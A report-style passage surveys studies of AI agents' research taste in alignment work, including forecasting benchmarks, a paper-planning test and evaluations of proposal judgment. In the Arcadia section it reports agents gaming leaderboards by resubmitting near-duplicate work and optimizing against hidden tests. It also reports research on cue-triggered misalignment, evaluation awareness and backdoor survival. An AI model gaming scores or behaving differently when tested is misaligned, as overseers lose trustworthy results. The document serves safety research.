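Researchers can save the most compute if they recognize a poor experiment before running it. In TasteVal, they can learn from each score before choosing the next experiment, so a good result doesn't show that they predicted well from the start.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately, using 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. They gave a model the description of an experiment and the scores of the experiments before it, and the model predicted the next score. They divided each error by the average change between successive scores earlier in that run, so an error of 0.5 means the prediction missed by half the average change.

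A forecaster who always repeats the last score has an average error of 0.61. Because of random variation in training and scoring, even a perfect forecaster couldn't get below about 0.21. The best models' error is about halfway between these two values and has been falling by only about 0.05 a year, so better prediction probably doesn't explain much of the rapid growth in the compute multiplier since December.

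Kanke tested foresight with no earlier results to help. For each of its five proposed follow-up experiments, an agent set a threshold that the result had to pass and estimated the probability that it would. Kanke scored these forecasts with the Brier score,

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability that the result of experiment i passes the threshold, and oᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the result passes and 0.64 if it doesn't.

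The agents showed some foresight. Their forecasts scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have scored by giving every experiment the pass rate from the other papers. Kanke also asked a fresh copy of each model to make the same forecasts from just the paper and the five written plans. The fresh copies did about equally well, with a difference of 0.006 that was within the noise. Searching the literature and reading the code gave the original agents no measurable advantage. This may be partly because each plan had to be detailed enough for a separate agent to carry out, which left the agent that wrote it knowing little that wasn't in the plan.

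The agents' rankings were less useful than their forecasts. In 38% of cases, an agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the judging models valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the top-ranked experiment did only 3 percentage points better than the one the agent had written down first, with an interval from −8 to 15.

The agents' first choices were also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new. A team with enough compute for one experiment in five that ran only these first choices should expect to run about a fifth of the worthwhile experiments, the same as if it had picked at random.

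The agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and to prefer experiments that were likely to pass. Their first choices passed the threshold in 47% of cases and their last choices in 29%. Experiments that missed the threshold could still be informative. When a sound experiment missed it, the reviewing models found clear evidence in half the cases, usually against the hypothesis. In one example, experiments from four sets of proposals tested the same idea, and all four results supported it. Three passed with a threshold of 5 percentage points, and the fourth failed with a threshold of 8.

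The models also differed in what they proposed. Of the 194 experiments that were sound, valuable and new, only 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. Across all the proposals, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that did this. These two models also set stricter tests, and their experiments passed less often. Someone who chose a model by how often its predictions came true could end up with one that proposes safer and less interesting experiments.

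Kanke also tested teams, in which two copies of a model drafted experiments, a third criticized them, and a fourth chose the final five. A team produced 0.71 more worthwhile experiments out of five than a single agent, but the interval included zero (−0.10 to 1.52), and the average cost rose from $15.31 to $23.93. The extra discussion may have improved the choice of experiments, but it didn't clearly save money.

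Kanke's results seem less favourable to the models than TasteVal's, but the two tests measure different skills. Kanke's agents couldn't revise a plan after seeing a result, and they had no single score to aim for. They also had little reason to rank the experiments carefully, because every one would run anyway. Kanke suggests giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own proposals, and giving people the same budget. That would be a much more direct test of the skill that saves compute, and it would add the human comparison that the study lacks.

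### Planning the rest of a safety paper

In a July 2026 test, researchers took four recent alignment papers, hid everything except each paper's main finding, and asked seven models to predict which experiments came next. Each model made up to 64 proposals at a time. Another language model decided whether each proposal matched one of the hidden experiments. To match, a proposal had to change the same thing and measure it in a comparable way, but it could predict the opposite result.

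Together, the models found all 8 hidden findings of one paper, 10 of 12 for another, 7 of 9 for a third, and 2 of 7 for the last. The results varied more between papers than between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the more capable Fable 5 on all four papers, but four attempts per setting were too few to rank the models reliably.

The hardest paper was about models trained on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples. Such a model can seem well behaved in ordinary tests and then misbehave when a prompt contains a cue connected with the harmful examples. The models proposing experiments suggested the natural next steps, such as changing the proportion of harmful data. But five of the seven hidden findings concerned inoculation prompting, a safety technique in which developers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody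 asks. The paper tested whether a model trained this way could still misbehave when a prompt contained the right cue, and none of the models proposed that test.

The researchers then told three models one of the findings about inoculation prompting and tried again. The models proposed the closest related experiment in about a quarter of the 35 attempts, but never proposed either of the two deeper ones.

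A proposal can be good without matching what the authors did, so a low score on this test isn't necessarily a sign of bad taste. One model suggested giving the finished model to testers who hadn't seen the training data, to see whether they could find the cue. The experiment is sensible and its answer would matter to anyone who audits models, but it earned no credit. The connection with inoculation prompting is also close to problem selection, since the authors had moved from explaining their first finding to asking whether a known safety technique has the same weakness.

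Making more proposals helped on some papers. On the paper with 12 hidden findings, Fable 5 found an average of 2.8 with four proposals and 6.0 with 64. On the hardest paper, the models together found two findings with four proposals each, and raising the limit to 64 added none.

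## Interpreting ambiguous results when no score settles the question

An agent can choose a sensible experiment, run it without bugs and still get a result that fits several conclusions, because most alignment experiments measure only a proxy for what researchers want to know.

### A deception score that falls

Suppose a team trains a model to be more honest. Before training, the model deceives the user in 40% of the test scenarios, and afterwards it does so in 10%. The code is correct and repeated runs give the same figures.

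The model may have become less deceptive. It may also have become better at recognizing tests and now behave honestly only when it detects one. Or it may have learned a narrower habit, such as admitting mistakes in conversations like those in its training, and still deceive people elsewhere.

Running the same test again would only make the 10% estimate more precise. The team needs prompts for which the three explanations predict different results. It could vary whether a prompt looks like a test and whether it resembles the training examples. The table gives the share of deceptive answers to expect if each explanation alone were true.

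| Prompts | Less deception | Recognizes tests | Narrow habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training examples, look like a test | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Like the training examples, look like ordinary use | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Unlike the training examples, look like a test | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Unlike the training examples, look like ordinary use | 10% | 40% | 40% |

The original test covered only the first row, where all three explanations predict the same result. A real result would probably be a mixture. Figures of 10%, 15%, 30% and 35% would suggest mostly a narrow habit, with a little test recognition.

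Writing the prompts is the difficult part. If the ordinary-looking prompts also differ from the tests in topic or length, that could explain a difference in the results. Matched pairs of prompts reduce this problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. Changing a road trip to a fishing trip in a question about boredom raised the rate from 0% to 8.7%.

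Such low rates are easy to miss. If 4.3% of answers are bad, the chance that 20 answers all look fine is 0.957^20, or about 42%. With 100 answers it is about 1%.

In another experiment, closer to the honesty example, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code, which made them misbehave broadly, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models then passed the standard tests, but misbehaved again when the prompt contained cues related to code. These experiments began with deliberately harmful data, so they show that misbehavior can survive corrective training unnoticed, but not how often this happens in practice.

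Test recognition is harder to rule out. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six models using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. On every model, the probe scored a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the models answered questions from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had noticed a test, so reading the answers isn't enough. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model later doesn't reveal whether it recognized the test while answering the original prompt.

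The team could instead weaken the internal signal and repeat the deception test. If deception rose back towards 40%, and an equally strong change in a random direction didn't have the same effect, test recognition would be the likely explanation. Even this might not be decisive, because earlier work summarized in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* found that such interventions change safety-related behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, across models.

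Most of these checks take little compute because they reuse a model the team has already trained. Ruling out chance takes more because the team has to train the model again. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) studied a method that adds alignment training before the usual final stages, and found that the method's effects carried over inconsistently to behaviours the training couldn't demonstrate. Because of the compute required, the study used only one training run for most of its conditions.

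### Two rejected papers

A researcher with good experimental taste would think of these checks without being told. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents have this judgment by giving them the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. Those papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

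One question was whether researchers can break a model's persona into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for a model that predicts from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data makes the model less accurate, and it should use something specific to that type of model.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, including repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. Of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand, 9 had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. Most of their objections were about what the agents chose to do and how they interpreted the results.

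| | Personas | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Five apparently hand-picked traits; small training sets with little justification | Mostly artificial changes to the data, although suitable real data existed |
| Execution | No charts of results; dense prose | Rebuilt a rival method whose code was public; unclear which alarm produced the main results |
| Interpretation | Counted trait-related words to measure a trait, after training on text full of such words | Concluded from a few failed signals that no internal signal could work |

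The division isn't exact. Counting words was a poor choice of measure, and it became an error of interpretation when the agent treated the count as evidence of control over a trait.

One result in the persona paper is ambiguous in much the same way as the deception score. The agent trained models on the style of a misaligned model, without the harmful content, and they didn't become broadly misaligned. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, thought this might be a significant finding, but he also suspected that the agent failed to produce any misalignment largely because its training sets were small. The agent could have tested this by training a model on an equally small set of openly harmful examples. If that model had become misaligned, the size of the training set wouldn't have been the problem.

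AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that six failed signals don't prove that no signal works. But the agents gave the most serious objections similar weight to the many minor ones, and responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one in the remaining 110. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

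This suggests the failure was one of judgment more than knowledge. The same model, Opus 4.8, came close to the expert baseline in TasteVal, where it saw a reliable score after each experiment. Here it had to judge how serious a bad result was without such a score.

Two papers are a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether the cause was poor judgment, a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Africa had also predicted in March that AI would be slow to acquire research taste, so he wasn't a neutral judge. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have led them to overstate negative results. Still, a second attempt at the alarm with GPT-5.6 Sol, in different agent software, had most of the same faults,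 although it did find and use real data.

### Agents that followed the metric and missed the purpose

Giving agents a score may not help if the score only loosely tracks what the researcher wants. Researchers at Arcadia Impact examined three of their own automated alignment runs, in which four to six Claude agents posted their work to a shared leaderboard. A typical run lasted 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. To find out what an agent was doing, the researchers copied its conversation partway through and asked the copy about its goal.

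In the first run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of attributes, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing one. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The run as a whole was not spoiled, but the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor and another had begun optimizing directly against the hidden test. A third had decided the test was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates, hoping for a lucky score.

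The second task was to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on) that would survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost at once, then built harder tests of their own and found a method that worked. The Arcadia team considers this run by far the most successful of the three, perhaps because the agents had nothing more to gain from the score.

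The third task had no clear measure of success. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were picking up their opinions from Claude, and language models scored the drafts. The agents soon worked out that the scores were noisy and resubmitted the same text until a copy scored well. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. When the researchers asked for better research, the agents mostly kept following their original instruction to maximize the score.

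These agents correctly recognized that the scores were noisy, then used this to game the leaderboard, much as the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment had exploited flaws in their scoring system. Better interpretation alone wouldn't have prevented this. The instructions may have contributed by fixing the post's conclusion in advance, which the Arcadia team suspects made gaming seem acceptable.

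When the team repeated the second and third tasks, the agents behaved in much the same way. The repeat of the blog post task used Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, ran for longer and had no human intervention, but the agents again gamed the judges. Both sets of agents also chose the same main evidence, the share of changes to a widely used evaluation toolkit that Claude had written. A laboratory that repeats a run to check its conclusion may therefore get the same mistake again.

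### How sound papers can add up to a false assurance

Repeated mistakes matter most when a laboratory has to decide whether a new model is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents does much of the research on its successor. People and agents combine the findings into a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor isn't scheming. If the probability is high enough, the laboratory deploys the new model, which then helps assess the next one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment could be badly wrong even if every agent is trying to help.

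The argument begins with the fuzzy tasks that alignment research can't avoid. For example, somebody has to decide what a fall in a deception score implies about a deployed model, and people are often wrong about questions like this. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. If agents eventually design the metrics too, the metrics may contain the same hidden errors.

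Even without errors in any individual paper, people can combine the findings wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing evidence that a model isn't scheming, which all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2^10 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are worthless as evidence and the probability stays at 50%. Then

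P(scheming) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

The true figure is about 5%, fifty times the first estimate. Ten more papers based on the same theory would reduce the first estimate to about one in a million but barely change the true figure.

Other sciences make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in a medium that carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct themselves, because an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

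The Arcadia reruns and the similar failure of two companies' models on the alarm paper support the claim about correlated errors. The claim that agents' errors will be harder to catch than people's has less support. The experts who reviewed the two rejected papers easily saw what was wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They propose a direct test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

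### Which alignment research people can evaluate

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful, largely because he thinks people can evaluate a lot of alignment research fairly well. In "number go up" research, they only have to check whether a metric improved. In what he calls normal science, they have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but they can test an interpretation by checking a new prediction. In conceptual research, such as defining agency or planning an overall strategy, they have to judge the work before they can test it, so they can only think and argue about it.

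Carlsmith counts most experimental alignment work as normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. The deception example supports him, since a further experiment could distinguish between the three explanations. Alignment researchers can also run many such experiments quickly, with much better access to a model's internal workings than neuroscientists have to a brain's. Companies that want AI to do biology or design products face similar evaluation problems, so they have commercial reasons to solve them.

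People can also judge a piece of work by evaluating the process that produced it, which Carlsmith distinguishes from evaluating the output itself. For example, a manager whose checks would catch innocent bugs but not deliberately hidden ones can still rely on those checks if the manager has good reason to think the programmer is honest. With AI, this means studying how a model behaves on problems people can check and using that to predict its behavior on problems they can't.

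His plan is to automate experimental research first and use it to improve the evaluation of everything else. For example, researchers could withhold recent string theory results from a model's training data. They could then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well themselves, can reproduce the results with the model's help. If a method of supervision works there, it might also work for alignment questions on which even experts are unsure.

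Bowkis and colleagues recommend some very similar experiments, so the disagreement is mostly about whether success on checkable problems would carry over to the problems that matter. They argue that training a model to predict the results of honesty tests helps only as far as the tests measure honesty. Existing methods for splitting a hard judgment into easier ones also don't specify how to recombine the parts when their errors are correlated.

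Carlsmith accepts some of this. He considers a safety case partly conceptual because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgment. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI system as good at alignment research as the best human experts won't require major conceptual advances, but he thinks making superintelligence safe probably will. He also warns that a scheming model could distort the evidence about how it generalizes. So his hope is well founded for questions like what caused a deception score to fall, but weaker for whether a hundred such findings make a model safe.

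### When people can't check the work

An agent misinterpreting a result is a different problem from humans being unable to check its interpretation. An agent that sees a model's deception score fall and reports that the model is now honest has interpreted the result badly. But suppose another agent runs all the checks, correctly concludes that the model has learned a narrow habit, and delivers 200 pages of evidence to a researcher with two free hours. That agent's taste and execution were both good, but the researcher still can't tell its report from a convincing mistake, and so can't responsibly base a safety decision on it.

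Checking capacity may therefore be a separate bottleneck. Researchers who run their own experiments learn a lot about how far to trust a result while producing it, but when agents run the experiments, a person has to work this out afterwards. If each of 200 submissions takes 15 minutes to check, a person needs 50 hours to check one Arcadia run, about three times as long as the run itself. Reading a random sample is quicker but more likely to miss serious errors. If 10 of the 200 submissions contain one, a reviewer who reads 20 submissions has about a one in three chance of seeing none of the 10.

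Fifteen minutes may not be enough. The Arcadia team found that agents' descriptions of their work became harder to understand as a run went on. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because careful grading takes experts days. Rushed reviewers can also discard good work. In the repeat of the blog post task, the researcher had dismissed the whole run, but the check-ins showed that one agent had spent some time collecting real data from an online forum.

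AI reviewers could help if they are reliable. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. A second agent would then try to predict the conclusions of the original research from those studies alone. Accurate predictions would mean that little had been lost, though the condensed version would also preserve any shared mistakes.

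Teams can also consider how easy the results will be to check when they choose experiments. The four-row deception experiment produces a small table that a colleague can understand in minutes, and anyone who doubts it can read the prompts. If reviewers' time is the scarcest resource, an experiment like that may be more useful than an ambitious one that nobody has time to verify.

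## Whether models can tell which safety research is worth doing

An experiment is wasted if nobody needed the answer, even if a colleague can check it in minutes. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a proposal, "Structural Interventions for CoT Faithfulness", that a language model wrote in December 2025. A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and it is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. According to the proposal, breaking a question into smaller ones makes this reasoning more faithful. The project would look for other format changes that do the same, such as telling the model to check its work or cite its sources, and test whether their effects add up.

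The team submitted the proposal to the project selection for a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic without revealing that a model had written it, and it ranked last of 74. The fellowship's reviewers were judging whether the research was worth doing, which TasteVal doesn't test. But the ranking alone can't show whether the reviewers were right.

### What could serve as the right answer

Testing a model's judgment of research proposals requires right answers to compare it with. These could come from expert preferences, the field's later reception of the work, or the results of carrying out the idea.

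Experts can judge any proposal, including one that nobody will carry out, and they can consider how much its results would matter. But they may share a mistaken theory, be too impressed by good writing, or disagree with each other.

Citations and conference acceptances reflect real decisions by many people, and a program can collect them for thousands of papers. But they exist only for finished work, so they provide no information about most rejected ideas. Work that many other researchers can use also does better on both measures. A careful paper showing that a popular safety method fails on one model might prevent a serious mistake and still get few citations.

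Of the three, results come closest to measuring the idea itself. If researchers tried the format changes and the reasoning became no more faithful, the reviewers' low opinion would look justified. But the project would take months, and a disappointing result might be due to poor execution. A good result might not show that the idea was worth pursuing either, because the changes could raise the score on a faithfulness test without making it easier to catch a dangerous model.

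### How researchers' preferences became a benchmark

TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), a benchmark by Baig and colleagues, tests whether models can identify which of two proposals for empirical safety research an experienced researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues chose expert preference as the standard because many questions in safety research have no checkable answer yet.

The team began with 93 proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have led to each. One question was what research would help when defences against prompt injection do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in deployment. The team kept 45 questions, including some it had written itself. Claude drafted 80 proposals for each question and did most of the narrowing to three, which left 135 proposals of roughly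 280 words each. Since Claude had already discarded the drafts it considered weak, the remaining differences in quality may be especially hard for models to detect.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety then scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). They rated their confidence in each score as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals alone, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

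Two people who have just discussed a proposal may agree only because one persuaded the other. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's preferences with the scores of the two researchers in the other pair.

A comparison qualified for the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 comparisons, but a single proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 comparisons among 50 proposals. The researchers in the other pair agreed with 77% of the labels, excluding seven ties.

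### What the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows the researchers and a selection of the models.

| Judge | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Researchers in the other pair | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |

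Someone guessing at random would get half the 92 comparisons right on average, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or 5.2 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the guesser would score within 1.96 × 5.2 points of 50%, which is between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 is at the upper edge of this range, and the other 18 models are inside it. If 19 models all guessed independently, there would be a 38% chance that at least one scored above the range, so Fable 5's score alone is weak evidence that it can do the task.

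Fable 5's improvement with more thinking is somewhat better evidence. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both formats. But the ranking of the models depends a good deal on how the question is worded. Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62% when the team asked for its own judgment instead of asking it to predict a researcher's.

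The comparisons also overlap. Four proposals appear in ten comparisons each, so a model that misjudges one of them can get ten comparisons wrong. On the 52 comparisons without those proposals, the researchers agree 70% of the time and Fable 5 scores 62%. The gap is then 8 points instead of 17, and the margin of error for so few comparisons is about 14 points. In addition, three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38, so a model with good judgment but different priorities from theirs could do badly.

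Models did worst when both proposals answered the same question. With the question visible, Fable 5 scored 31% on these 18 comparisons and 69% on the 74 comparisons between proposals for different questions. The models saw the same instructions as the researchers, which were to judge a proposal's content and not how well it answered the question. Yet 42% of the models' written justifications in same-question comparisons relied mainly on how well the proposals answered the question, compared with 5% in the others. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on the same-question comparisons by an average of 17 points, or about three of the 18 comparisons, but Fable 5 still reached only 47%.

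Part of this failure probably has little to do with taste. Someone who asks for research on a problem normally wants the proposal that addresses it best, and the models had trouble judging proposals any other way.

Another test suggests where the models' priorities differ from the researchers'. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own overall choices (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated moderately with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51) but weakly with their own. The models could therefore often tell which idea was newer, but they gave this little weight. It is less clear whether the models misjudged importance or the researchers were too impressed by new ideas.

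Showing the models examples of the researchers' earlier judgments helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. Models often turned the examples into crude rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked.

### Why researchers disagree

Before discussion, researchers agreed with those in the other pair on 53% of preferences, which is hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among strongly confident opinions, but such opinions were unusual.

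| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, and before discussion, agreement was only slightly higher when researchers were strongly confident. The 68% figure comes from only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion and has a margin of error of at least 11 points, so the rise from 59% could be due to chance.

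Two results still suggest that discussion helps. Averaging the two partners' original scores instead of having them talk gave agreement of only 57%. For all seven researchers who held strongly confident opinions after discussion, those opinions matched the other pair's more often than their first opinions had.

The 77% in the benchmark thus applies to a small set of unusually clear cases. On most of the proposals, these researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

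Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 identify the main cause of each of 129 disagreements, so the shares in the next table are approximate. The last column lists what might settle each kind of disagreement.

| Main cause | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% | Running the experiment |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Argument, if anything |
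| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Searching the literature |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer writing |
| Uncertainty about how well a proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other causes | 19% | |

In one discussion of three proposals, a researcher favoured the simplest, a direct check of whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, because it seemed a sensible first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another. They understood each other's reasons but still disagreed.

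### Whether anyone had enough time

The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them, which comes to ten minutes per proposal, often in an area where they weren't experts. The models apparently couldn't search for earlier work. One could therefore reasonably object that neither the people nor the models could form a considered opinion.

The people also had an advantage, because the 77% is for researchers who had talked to a colleague, while each model worked alone. A fairer comparison would let several copies of a model discuss the proposals and search the literature. This might not help the models much, since only Fable 5 clearly benefited from thinking longer.

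More reading time would probably reduce the disagreement among people, because misreadings, confusing text and unfamiliarity with earlier work account for 32% of it. But it wouldn't do much about the 44% that comes from different expectations and priorities.

The fellowship selection seems to have given reviewers more time, up to 30 minutes per proposal. For that trial, a model wrote 40 proposals, one member of the team chose three, and the other two members picked the final two. The team matched the format of the human proposals and made small edits. Out of 74 proposals, the faithfulness proposal came last, and the other, about the security of automated monitoring, came 37th. No reviewer noticed that a model had written them.

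Baig and colleagues conclude that when a person selects from a model's proposals, some will seem comparable to human ones, at least to reviewers with limited time. One mid-ranked proposal is weak evidence for this. The trial may be as informative about human judgment as about models. Three safety researchers considered the faithfulness proposal one of the best two of 40, but the reviewers considered it the worst of 74. Both groups could be right if the other 38 were even worse, but noisy judgment would produce the same pattern.

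The faithfulness proposal has a visible weakness in its first step, which is to sort possible format changes into categories. The team later wrote in its instructions to Claude that inventing categories is the most damaging habit of model-written proposals. However, nobody reports whether the reviewers disliked the proposal for that reason.

In another comparison, model-written and paraphrased human proposals each won about half the time. This doesn't show that they were equally good, because the reviewers agreed with one another only about half the time. Such reviewers would also split evenly between excellent proposals and poor ones.

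### Using the later fate of papers

TastyBench used citations instead of opinions. Its measure is citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations:

V(t) = dC/dt

Here C is the total number of citations at time t. A paper that many researchers quickly build on has a high velocity. Mahajan and colleagues took 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and ranked them by monthly citations over 15 months. Models read a description of each paper's idea without its results, then chose between two papers at a time. The team turned these choices into a second ranking.

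On TastyBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the real ranking of papers, however the team worded the question. Longer descriptions of the methods didn't help much. Given the full introduction and methods section, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one, but those sections often discuss the results. The test was hard in one respect, because every paper had at least 20 citations and the models had to rank papers that had all had some success. No human tried the task, so TastyBench can't show whether the models were worse than people. Another limitation is that the papers were about capabilities research, not safety research.

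*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models more information. Agents searched an offline snapshot of papers, publication histories and citation counts, then predicted events after the snapshot ended. In one task, an agent predicted which of four new papers from the same conference would receive the most citations. In others, it predicted a paper's award or identified which professor had written an anonymous paper. Ye and colleagues call these outcomes "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check a citation count, but it is only a proxy for the quality of an idea.

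Searching the snapshot improved results over answering from memory by about 60 percentage points on the tasks about professors, about 10 on citations and very little on awards. On 122 papers published after the cutoff, the best model chose the correct one of four award levels 34% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The agents did well when the answer depended on collecting scattered facts, but much worse when they had to predict a committee's judgment, which is closer to taste but also partly luck.

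A safety team might settle for a model that rejects proposals whose experiments can't test their hypotheses. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* for this purpose. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on the reviewers' scores, keeping only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed.

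Under an ordinary prompt, 12 models approved an average of 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The table applies the average rates to 100 sound and 100 unsound proposals.

| Prompt | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
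| Ordinary | 92 | 74 | 55% |
| Strict | 36 | 20 | 64% |

If every proposal were approved, half of those approved would be sound. The ordinary prompt barely raises this share. The strict prompt raises it to 64% but loses nearly two thirds of the sound proposals. GPT-5.4 approved 75% of the sound proposals under the ordinary prompt and none under the strict one.

The models' judgments did depend on the content of the proposals. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiment was severely mismatched to the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It could recognize a glaring flaw but often missed subtler ones.

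The conference reviewers had seen the results, which might have influenced their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound. But there is no human score to compare this with, and the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the best available.

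### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

Two earlier studies show how much an opinion can change once the results are known. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 language processing researchers to write ideas and review ideas without knowing their source. Reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which breaks the studies down into their steps, gives the novelty scores as 5.64 for the model and 4.84 for the experts.

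In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the finished projects blind. The table uses the figures in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* to show how the average scores changed.

| Score | Change for the model's ideas | Change for the experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
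| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before execution, the model's ideas were ahead on effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. After execution they were behind, 4.13 to 4.78, although that difference isn't statistically significant. Reviewers who read only a plan have to guess how the experiment will turn out, and they seem to have overestimated the model's ideas.

The model dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the quality of current models' ideas. They are more useful as a warning about expert preference. A model wrote every proposal in TASTE, so a general bias towards models' ideas wouldn't change which proposal wins, but a bias towards proposals that sound convincing could. Carrying out both proposals in a dozen TASTE pairs, with the same agent and budget, would show whether the preferred one usually leads to better research.

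### Choosing a direction and choosing an approach

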